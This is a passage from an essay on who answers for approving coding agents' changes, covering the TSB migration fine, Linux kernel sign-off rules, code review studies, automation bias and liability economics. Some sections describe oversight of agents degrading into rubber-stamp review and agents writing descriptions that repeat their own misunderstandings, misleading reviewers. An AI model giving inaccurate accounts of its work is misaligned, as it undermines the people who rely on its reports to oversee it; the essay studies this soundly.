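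The regime faced a test in April 2018, when TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer system. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the technology company building the new system. SABIS and TSB had the same Spanish parent company, and Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish business before he joined the bank.

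TSB required its senior executives to attest in writing that their departments were ready. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph vouching for SABIS. The board received them in a 972-page memorandum on 18 April, two days before the migration weekend. Once the migration was complete, returning to the old system would be practically impossible.

Abarca's paragraph relied on a letter that SABIS had sent him on 5 April, before it had finished testing. The letter passed on assurances from three of the four suppliers that SABIS considered critical. SABIS had asked for the assurances only the day before, and most came with caveats about unfinished work. Abarca wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon," but he did not ask for an updated letter, and the board's papers did not include the original.

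TSB moved its data successfully, but many customers then couldn't use its website, app or telephone service. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve them all. Two regulators fined it £48.65 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. It also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

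The regulator fined Abarca separately for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his income of about £777,000 for the previous tax year, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early, so he paid £81,620.

Abarca had the authority to object and had been instrumental in postponing the migration once. He also had long experience of such projects and knew he might have to answer for this one. But he lacked evidence that SABIS was ready, and he signed anyway. An engineer does something similar if she approves a pull request because the agent's summary lists all the tests as passed.

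It is unclear whether the regime has made other executives more careful. The law firm Macfarlanes noted in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that regulators had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but investigations aren't evidence that behaviour has improved. In the regulator's 2020 review, the great majority of firms reported that the regime had a good effect on behaviour, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

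### Why American software engineers have no seal

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and in 2013 the national council of licensing boards introduced an exam for them. The council gave the exam five times, to 81 candidates in total, and dropped it after April 2019.

Supporters of licensing software engineers, such as the computer scientist David Parnas, argued that software now controlled machines that could kill people, so the public needed the same protection it had from unqualified bridge designers. A licence would guarantee some minimum knowledge. It would also make it easier for an engineer to refuse to release unsafe software, because she could tell her employer that she would lose her licence.

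The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computing professionals, opposed licensing. It argued that the field had no settled body of knowledge that would reliably produce safe software, so a licence would give the public false assurance. Candidates also normally had to pass a general engineering exam that covered subjects many programmers had never studied.

The licence also had little practical use. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, as a large share of programmers do, and a company can release an app without an engineer's seal. The low number of candidates therefore shows that few people needed the licence, but it is poor evidence about whether compulsory licensing would have made software safer.

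Coding agents make the association's objection stronger, since a licence earned ten years ago would be little evidence of someone's ability to check an agent's work today. But the point about refusal is still a good one. An engineer whose manager wants forty agent changes merged by the evening can't object that she would be risking her licence, and she may be able to refuse only by risking her job.

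### The Linux kernel's sign-off line

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Its developers adopted a sign-off rule in 2004, after a company called SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. Each contribution must include a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding this line, contributors certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under an open-source licence. They do not have to certify that the code works.

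Reviewers can add a different line, "Reviewed-by", which does concern quality. By adding it, a reviewer states that she has carried out a technical review, has told the submitter about any problems, and is satisfied with the response. This is the kernel's wording, which the code review tool Gerrit reproduces in its documentation. The statement doesn't guarantee that the code will work either, but it is much more specific than a click on an approval button.

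The project adopted its AI rule after its maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, met in late 2025. They agreed that people must remain accountable for contributions and that purely machine-generated ones were unwelcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The current rule, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check that it complies with the licence, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility.

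Instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs also require them to try to reproduce each nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, and state plainly what they couldn't test. An assistant must never send the result to the maintainers itself.

Contributors can take as long as they need to understand code before submitting it, and maintainers can reject anything. The main penalty for abusing maintainers' trust is exclusion. In 2021, a senior maintainer banned contributions from the whole University of Minnesota after researchers there sent the project deliberately flawed changes to see whether reviewers would notice.

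The maintainers had less success requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI coding tools with an "Assisted-by" line. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), only about 10% of 18,533 changes in a recent version carried the line, though developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others ignored it. A developer had already pointed out on the Linux kernel mailing list in July 2026 that nobody could prove AI use if a contributor denied it.

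In October the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement, and the current rule no longer includes it. Under his proposal, contributors would still be fully responsible. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in the same discussion that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

Maintainers can enforce the Signed-off-by rule because they can see when the line is missing. A missing Assisted-by line, however, could mean either that the contributor didn't use AI or that she didn't admit it. Maintainers also can't tell from a Signed-off-by line whether the person reviewed the code as the rule requires, and no study has measured whether people do. Nor does the rule limit how much reviewers have to read. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer stopped reviewing memory management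 code because of the volume of poor AI submissions.

### When does a signature change behaviour?

The British audit study is the best evidence that a personal signature can change behaviour, though the cause of the change is open to dispute. The other cases are more useful for showing what was missing when a signature failed. Together, the cases suggest six conditions for a signature to work, though nobody has tested them individually. The last column applies them to an ordinary pull request approval.

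| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Does an ordinary approval meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | British auditors issued more qualified reports after they had to sign personally | Usually, if the company requires an approval before merging |
| Competence | Knight's chief executive certified controls without knowing about their gaps | Partly. The platform checks the approver's access rights but not her knowledge of the code |
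| Time | TSB's board received 972 pages two days before the migration weekend | Not reliably. Nothing in the approval process reserves time for reading |
| Independence | Abarca vouched for a company he used to run | Partly. The approver is often a colleague of the person who assigned the task, with the same manager and deadline |
| A record | Linux reviewers state what they did, while TSB's board never saw the letter behind Abarca's assurance | Partly. The platform records who approved the change, but not what she examined |
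| A credible sanction | Missouri revoked two engineers' licences, and a regulator fined Abarca | Rarely. Any penalty is up to her employer, and no licence is at stake |

Only the power to refuse is usually present, and even that may exist only on paper if managers reward engineers for merging quickly.

A signature can fail even when most of the conditions are met. Abarca met at least four of them and still passed on an assurance he hadn't checked. Dutch audit partners probably met as many as British ones, but their audits did not visibly improve.

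Penalties are the easiest condition for a company to add, because it only has to announce that approvers will answer for any fault they miss. If it doesn't also give them more time, careful engineers may hold up harmless changes to protect themselves, while others keep approving changes and hope they have missed nothing. When American regulators proposed naming audit partners, audit firms similarly predicted that partners who feared personal liability would order unnecessary checks and become less willing to use their own judgement.

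## Can an approving engineer check what agents write?

An approving engineer can usually refuse a change, but first she has to notice a problem. Whether she notices one depends on what reading code can reveal and how much of the code she has time to read.

### What review caught before agents

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections at IBM in 1976. Participants prepared in advance, met under a trained moderator and verified every correction before the code moved on. Kamalı and colleagues say Fagan reported that inspections could catch most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%. But the meetings were slow, and many teams later switched to lighter reviews, in which a colleague reads the change alone when time allows.

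Lighter reviews produce few comments about defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli sorted 570 review comments from Microsoft. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested ways to make the code cleaner or easier to read. Yet programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Their greatest difficulty was understanding the change.

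Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, also drew on Microsoft's experience and reported that about 15% of review comments concerned possible defects. They found that reviewers' comments were more useful when they knew the code. The code's authors judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when she was new to that part of the code, but 67% by her third review of it.

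That paper's title claims more than its data support. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the 15% doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. If a reviewer writes 20 comments and three are about defects, she may have caught every defect in the change, or three out of thirty.

Defects that appear after release are better evidence. *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* examined three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Components had more defects after release if fewer of their changes were reviewed, if reviewers took little part in the discussion, or if reviewers lacked expertise in that area. An earlier version of the study linked low review coverage to as many as two extra defects per component, and low participation to as many as five. But *The End of Code Review* points out that disciplined teams may both review more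 and write better code, so this correlation doesn't prove that the reviews prevented the defects.

### Sixty changes and ten hours

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approval loses its meaning once changes arrive much faster than people can understand them. They define two terms for any decision *D*, such as merging a change. Someone has authority over *D* if the organisation recognises her as the person who decides. She has capacity for *D* if, in the time available, she can work out what the change does and how it might fail. There is a responsibility vacuum if the change goes ahead and nobody had both:

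vacuum(*D*) ⇔ *D* occurred, and no one had both authority over *D* and capacity for *D*

Let *G* be the number of changes that need approval each day, and *H* the number that reviewers can properly understand in a day. While *G* is no larger than *H*, reviewers can examine every change. As *G* grows beyond *H*, they have less time for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once *G* exceeds *H* multiplied by some threshold *τ*, review stops working as a check altogether. Reviewers then approve changes because the tests passed or the agent reported success. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They do not estimate *τ*, which depends on the complexity of the changes and on the reviewers' expertise and tools.

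Suppose agents at the ticket company open 60 changes a day and each takes 30 minutes to understand. Reading them all would take 30 hours. Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing, so a team of eight has about ten hours a day. *H* is therefore 20 and *G* is 60, so the team can properly read a third of the changes. If it divides its time equally among all of them, each gets ten minutes.

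The paper presents an argument without data. The sudden threshold is its least convincing part, because ten minutes may be plenty to review a spelling correction but far too little for a new payment system. As the load grows, review would probably fail for complicated changes first and simple ones later.

The definition also applies to only one decision at a time. The ticket company's engineers could have spent 30 minutes on any one of the 60 changes, but not on all of them. If they studied a new button colour and skipped a change to the payment system, they chose badly, but there was strictly no vacuum over the payment change, because somebody with authority could have understood it.

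Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong, which makes the problem more manageable. If only 15 of the 60 changes could do serious damage, the team could read all 15 in seven and a half hours, provided it could identify them.

There is some evidence that the volume of changes matters more to review than whether AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects, starting in early 2024. Changes with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to be reviewed by a person other than the author, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The review rate was lowest for "fleet operators", people who merge very large numbers of changes. Other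 people reviewed less than 30% of their changes, down from about 50% in early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI.

Even a recorded review may be brief. The software company PostHog says in *Can software factories actually work?* that agents write about 70% of its pull requests and that people "skim" at least 80% of those.

### A company that doubled its output

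*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company encouraged developers to experiment with AI tools and did not limit their use, so the paper treats the company's results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

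By April 2026, AI accounted for about 90% of the company's pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
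| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what we would expect if people can carefully review only a limited amount of code. But whether she commented doesn't prove whether she read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people's comments on AI-generated changes often steer an agent rather than assess its work.

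Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code without checking it. It took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other code by the same author in the same month, after He and colleagues adjusted for size. They found no extra rounds of revision. However, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code across 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

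Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the AI reviewers made up for the missing people, or perhaps human comments had never prevented many reversals. But reversals are a poor measure of harm, for several reasons:

- Programmers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones.
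- Nobody reverses a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole or a slightly wrong tax calculation.
- Reversing a change to the code does not bring back data that it deleted.
- A steady share of a growing total means more failures. If a company reverses 2% of its changes, it reverses 20 out of 1,000 but 62 out of 3,100.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also found no rise in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes, but they could not link each fix to the change that caused the fault.

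### Do extra checks make matters worse?

Companies often respond to a failure by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that when reviewers are overloaded, adding checks widens the gap between what they approve and what they understand. Passed checks are much quicker to read than the code, so reviewers look at the checks instead. Over time they become less familiar with the code, and *H* falls.

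The figures from He and colleagues fit the first half of this claim better than the second. AI review spread as the share of pull requests with human comments fell, but the increase in changes alone could have caused that fall. *H* doesn't seem to have shrunk, since the median reviewer commented on as many changes as before. Across the company, the number of changes with human comments probably rose, because 21% of the larger total is more than 39% of the original total.

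Even if checks do discourage reading, they may still make software safer. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested two AI models on 25 pull requests that broke coding rules and five that were clean. With feedback from an external rule checker, both models repaired more of the violations than they did alone or with a review by GitHub Copilot. Copilot was at a slight disadvantage because it reviewed the changes without custom instructions. But its comments also led each model to make unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs on the clean pull requests. Noisy checks can therefore create more code for people to review.

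Romanchuk and Bondar accept that automated checks catch errors. Their claim is about whether anybody understands the change, and it is plausible but untested. But ticket buyers mainly care whether the site charges them twice, and a check that catches a double charge helps them even if no engineer reads the code.

### Do AI reviewers find more than people?

Monperrus argues that AI agents should take over the review of routine changes because human review of agents' code has become a rubber stamp. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of how well they would do this. It uses 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. A human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and in the rest it was found only afterwards. AI reviewers then examined each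 original change without being told that it contained a bug.

The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Human reviewers had caught 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, so the two figures don't show that AI is better. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but failed to find about 20% of those they had caught. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, which is the 50% that the humans caught plus 64.2% of the other half.

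The test did not measure false alarms, and it left out bugs that nobody has found yet. But AI reviewers are improving quickly. The best model's catch rate rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July, so the July figure is probably already out of date.

The AI reviewers' performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on 800 pull requests from one large company's private code. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To spot the others, a reviewer needed to know about the rest of the system or run the code, but the AI reviewers rarely ran anything. People were also relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

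AI reviewers also tended to accept written claims about the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working in both a code comment and the description of the change. This is a particular danger when an agent writes both the code and the description, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its description. A hurried engineer who reads only the description will then be misled too.

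A person working with an AI assistant doesn't necessarily have the strengths of both. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-generated reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. *CR-Bench* found that AI reviewers can produce a lot of noise when told to find every hidden issue.

Yang and colleagues would let agents work unsupervised only on narrow, low-stakes changes and leave the final decision on anything important to an accountable person. Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes. They disagree mostly about the many ordinary features and bug fixes in between, where the need for human approval may change with each new model.

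### Automation bias

People who work with an automated aid tend to rely on it instead of looking for evidence themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. An engineer might overlook a double-charging bug because all the tests passed, though none covered that case. In a commission error, a person follows the aid despite better evidence. An engineer might approve a script because the agent's summary mentions only test data, although the script names the live database.

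In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not have the same benefit.

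This suggests that it matters what a company holds its engineers accountable for. The company that He and colleagues studied judged its progress by merged pull requests per engineer, which rewards speed. An engineer with that target has little reason to spend an hour on a suspicious change, even if her name is on the approval.

Professional pilots responded differently from the students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in a flight simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task. Those with a less reliable aid made more errors, unless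 they were accountable.

These were simulations, so we can learn little from them about an engineer who has ten minutes to do thirty minutes of reading. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that such an engineer relies on automated signals out of necessity rather than bias, and holding her accountable doesn't give her more time to read.

Distrust of AI may not lead to more checking. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they described checking both in largely similar ways. They also wanted a clearly accountable person behind each change.

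### When is it fair to blame the approving engineer?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who take the blame for a machine they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, these people absorb the blame and so protect the system and the companies behind it. Farrag and Saber see the same structure in the documentation for coding agents.

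An approving engineer can easily end up being blamed for other people's decisions, because the record shows her name but not the manager who set her workload or the vendor who chose the default settings. Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code, where "a named human must bear legal accountability". But if human review of agents' code provides as little assurance as Monperrus believes, the named person would be there mainly to take the blame.

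However, not every approver is in a moral crumple zone. It is fair to blame an engineer who has only six changes to review in a day and approves, without reading it, a script that plainly deletes every live order. She had time to read the script, would have seen the problem if she had, and had the authority to reject it.

Suppose an engineer has 60 changes to approve in a day and reads the 20 that look most dangerous. It would be unfair to blame her for missing a fault in another change that was described as a spelling correction. If she had spent the day reading spelling corrections and approved a new payment system unread, she would deserve some blame for that choice, but her manager would still be responsible for the workload.

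An engineer can also read a change carefully and miss a bug. Yang and colleagues found that more than half of the open-source bugs they studied, and more than three quarters of those in private code, were not visible in the changed lines. Missing such a bug is weak evidence of carelessness. A fairer test is whether a competent reviewer with the same time and information would probably have caught it.

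Even an overloaded engineer can be at fault if she lets colleagues believe she has read a change when she hasn't. They may skip their own checks because she approved it. She could instead leave the change unapproved or write that she had only looked at the test results. But if her manager punishes people for doing either, much of the blame for the misleading approval moves to the manager.

Hindsight makes judgements of the approving engineer harsher. After an outage, investigators may spend days on the one change that caused it, and the fault soon looks obvious. The engineer saw that change among dozens of others, with nothing to mark it out. To judge her fairly, investigators need to know what else was waiting for her approval that day and how long she had to read the change.

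## Which division of losses gives someone a reason to take care?

An engineer can deserve blame for a careless approval even if making her pay for the damage would be pointless. Economists who study liability mostly set blame aside and ask what each party would do differently if it knew beforehand that it would bear the loss.

### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible, since preventing every accident would cost too much. One way is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the accident most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

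Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a coding agent will destroy the ticket company's live orders, which would cost $2 million. The company can have engineers review the agent's changes properly. This costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. The tool vendor can add a safeguard, such as a prompt that names the live database before a deletion. This costs $1,000 a year for this customer and cuts the chance to 1%. The two together cut it to 0.25%. The aim is to minimise

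total expected cost = cost of precautions + chance of accident × size of loss

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 2% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Review | $20,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Safeguard | $1,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $21,000 |
| Both | $21,000 | 0.25% | $5,000 | $26,000 |

The safeguard alone gives the lowest total cost, although review prevents more accidents. Adding review to the safeguard would cost $20,000 but reduce the expected loss by only another $15,000, so the vendor is the least-cost avoider.

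If the ticket company bears the whole loss, the vendor has no financial reason to spend $1,000. The company can't change the tool, so it compares $40,000 with $30,000 and pays for review. The total is $9,000 higher than it needs to be.

If the vendor bears the whole loss, it adds the safeguard, because that reduces its expected cost from $40,000 to $21,000. The company doesn't review, and the total expected cost is as low as possible.

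If the approving engineer bears the loss, probably nobody takes precautions. She can lose at most the $50,000 she has in assets. Review would cut her expected loss from $1,000 to $250, so she would save $750 by doing $20,000 worth of work. The company and the vendor have nothing at stake. The total expected cost stays at $40,000, and the victims of a $2 million accident receive at most $50,000. The engineer might also lose her job. If that cost her another $150,000, review would save her $3,000, which might lead her to read more carefully in the hours she has but wouldn't cover the cost of more hours.

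The least-cost avoider can change when someone thinks of another precaution. Suppose separate backups would cost the ticket company $2,000 a year and cut the loss from $2 million to $200,000. Backups alone would bring the total down to $6,000, far below any total in the table. But if the vendor had to compensate the company in full, the company would have no reason to pay for them. This is a good argument for reducing a careless customer's damages.

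Courts rarely have such exact figures. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts instead ask which party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. With coding agents, each side has part of the information. The vendor knows what a safeguard costs and how often agents misbehave across all its customers, while the ticket company knows what its orders are worth and where it keeps its backups.

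### Can customers pay for the safeguard?

The main objection is that the parties can correct a bad division of losses by contract. Ronald Coase made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If the ticket company bears all the losses, it expects to spend $30,000 on review and accidents. If the vendor supplied the safeguard, the company could stop reviewing and expect to lose $20,000. It would therefore pay up to $10,000 for the safeguard, which costs the vendor $1,000 to supply, and both would gain at any price in between.

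The same reasoning is the best defence of liability caps. A vendor that had to cover every loss would raise its price by about $21,000 to pay for the safeguard and the expected claims. A customer with good backups would rather pay the lower price and bear its own small risk. If the vendor can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same price, so the careful ones help pay for the careless ones' losses.

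Bargaining works well when a large customer with its own security staff negotiates with a vendor. It fails in several common situations:

- The customer can't tell whether the safeguard works. It won't pay $10,000 for a promise it can't check.
- Negotiating costs too much. The two sides have only $9,000 to gain, which a few days of lawyers' time could use up. Small customers usually accept standard terms.
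- The customer underestimates the risk. If it believes the chance of an accident is 0.1%, it expects to lose only $2,000 and won't pay much to avoid it.
- The customer has little to lose. A company with $50,000 in assets would pay at most $500 for the safeguard, which is less than it costs.
- The loss falls on strangers. People whose stolen data ends up for sale never had a chance to bargain with the vendor, and if they can't sue, neither company has a financial reason to protect them.

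Competition can help with the second problem, because a vendor can add the safeguard for everyone and include it in the price. This works only if customers can recognise a safer product and are willing to pay more for it.

### When is review worth the money?

Review becomes more valuable as the possible loss grows. If the chances stay the same, neither precaution is worth its cost for a loss below $100,000. Between $100,000 and about $2.7 million, the safeguard alone is best. Above that, it is worth adding review. If the safeguard isn't available, review is worthwhile above about $1.3 million.

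| Size of loss | Neither | Review | Safeguard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $20,250 | $1,500 | $21,125 |
| $2 million | $40,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 | $26,000 |
| $6 million | $120,000 | $50,000 | $61,000 | $36,000 |

With a $2 million loss, review is worth adding to the safeguard if review costs less than $15,000. Review alone is the best choice only if the safeguard costs more than $10,000, perhaps because the vendor would have to rebuild its product.

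These figures depend on engineers having time to read. If overloaded reviewers cut the chance from 2% to only 1.2%, the total is $44,000, which is worse than doing nothing.

Reviewing only the riskiest changes may be better. Suppose a quarter of the agent's changes carry 80% of the risk, and the company can identify them. Reviewing only those costs $5,000 and removes 60% of the risk. Combined with the safeguard, this cuts the chance to 0.4% and the total to $14,000.

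That result requires both parties to have a reason to act. The next table shows the total expected cost under three divisions of the loss and the precautions the parties would choose under each.

| Case | Company bears it all | Vendor bears it all | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $30,000 (review) | $21,000 (safeguard) | $21,000 (safeguard) |
| Company can review only the riskiest changes | $21,000 (review) | $21,000 (safeguard) | $14,000 (both) |
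| Loss of $6 million | $50,000 (review) | $61,000 (safeguard) | $36,000 (both) |

Bearing only part of the loss can give the vendor a reason to add a cheap safeguard. In the original example, any share above 20% is enough, whether or not the company reviews. Below 5%, the vendor never adds the safeguard. Between 5% and 20%, it adds the safeguard only if it expects the company not to review.

### Shared losses and hidden effort

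An even split of losses does not always give a company enough reason to take care. With a $5 million loss, it is still worth having both review and the safeguard. Adding review to the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $37,500, but a company that bears half the loss would save only $18,750, so it won't spend $20,000 on review.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that this is a general problem when people can observe only a team's joint result. If the members divide the whole result among themselves, no division gives all of them enough reason to make an effort. Suppose four people at the ticket company could each put in $1,000 worth of extra care, and each person's care would cut the expected loss by $2,000. If they share losses equally, each saves only $500 by putting in $1,000 worth of care, so none of them does it.

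The four would take care if each had to pay the full loss, but together they would then pay $8 million for a $2 million accident. Somebody outside the team would have to receive the other $6 million and would therefore profit from accidents. The problem would also disappear if the company could see how careful each person had been, but approval records don't show this.

Rewarding what the company can see may make things worse. Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that workers with several tasks shift their effort to those that bring rewards, so a strong reward for a task that is easy to measure can leave a harder-to-measure task undone. An engineer whose bonus depends on merged pull requests may lose more than $750 by reading slowly, in which case the bonus outweighs her expected share of an accident. Holmström and Milgrom found that a fixed salary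 can be better than a bonus in such cases.

### Careful companies can still run too many risks

Negligence and strict liability can both give a company a reason to take precautions. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains that they have different effects on how much of a risky activity the company undertakes.

Suppose the ticket company considers using an agent on another project. It would take every precaution the law requires, but an expected loss of $20,000 to outsiders would remain. The project would earn the company $12,000. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it would go ahead, and society would be $8,000 worse off. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the $20,000, so it would drop the project.

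This difference matters for coding agents because they make it easy to produce extra changes. A company can follow sensible procedures for every change and still cause more harm by making ten times as many. A court judging negligence would normally ask whether the company handled the faulty change carefully, not whether it should have written less software.

Strict liability also requires less of the court, because a judge applying negligence well must work out which precautions were worth their cost, while a strictly liable vendor can make that calculation itself. But Shavell's comparison leaves out the cost of running the legal system, people's dislike of risk, and fairness. Strict liability would give more victims valid claims, and handling those claims costs money.

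### When the liable party can't pay

Someone who is judgment-proof has too few assets to pay for the harm she may cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. She may therefore take too little care and do too much of the risky activity.

Negligence reduces this problem because a party that takes the required care avoids liability. Suppose the safeguard is unavailable and the law makes the ticket company liable. Under strict liability, review cuts the company's chance of losing its assets by 1.5 percentage points, so the company will spend the $20,000 on review only if it has more than about $1.33 million in assets. Under a negligence rule that requires review, reviewing removes the whole 2% chance of having to pay, so $1 million in assets is enough.

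A liability cap gives even a rich vendor the incentives of a poor one, at least towards its customers. If the vendor owes the ticket company no more than $12,000 after an accident, the safeguard saves it only $120 a year in expected payments, so it won't spend $1,000 on the safeguard for that reason alone.

When an employee can't pay for the harm she causes, the usual solution is to make her employer liable. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, finds that this is almost always at least as efficient as making the employee alone liable, provided that the two can cheaply agree on how to divide the risk and enforce the agreement. Otherwise, which rule is more efficient depends on, among other things, whether the employee can pay, how long she stays, and whether the employer can observe how careful she is.

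An employer has trouble enforcing care that it can't observe. It can order an employee to read every change, but she can skip one and say she read it. It can penalise her after an accident, but she has little money to lose and, if she dislikes risk, will want higher pay for accepting the threat of a penalty. Employer liability is more likely to improve precautions that the company controls directly, such as keys with narrower permissions, backups and enough paid time for review.

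Logs make an agent's actions easier to observe than an engineer's attention is, but Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well when agents act at great speed and scale and people can't interpret their decisions. For example, a log can show which database an agent deleted but may not help anyone predict the next deletion.

Employer liability generally doesn't extend to independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that this discourages companies from controlling workers directly, even when control is the best way to prevent harm, and encourages them to hire contractors who can't pay damages. For example, the ticket company could hire a two-person firm with no assets to run its agents. Making the company liable for carelessly choosing that firm would remove some of the advantage of doing so.

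### Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive

Insurance makes victims more likely to receive compensation, but it can also make the insured party less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. If an insurer charges the ticket company $40,000 a year for full cover whether or not it reviews, the company has no reason to review. If the premium matches the risk, spending $20,000 on review saves the company $30,000 by lowering its premium from $40,000 to $10,000.

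The insurer can offer that discount only if it can tell whether the company really reviews. Shavell's 1986 paper notes that insurers can check a safety device more easily than people's behaviour. An insurer could verify that an agent's key doesn't reach the live database and that backups are stored separately. Verifying that an engineer understood what she approved would be much harder.

Insurers have other tools, several of which Trout (2025) lists in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* They can monitor customers, require certain precautions, refuse claims from customers who broke the terms, or make customers pay the first part of any loss. If the ticket company had to pay the first $200,000, the safeguard would be worth $2,000 a year to it, more than its $1,000 cost. Review would be worth only $3,000.

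There are good precedents for insurers influencing safety practices. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, points out that American car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Insurers that covered hacking losses sent companies questionnaires about their security, and these became a common checklist.

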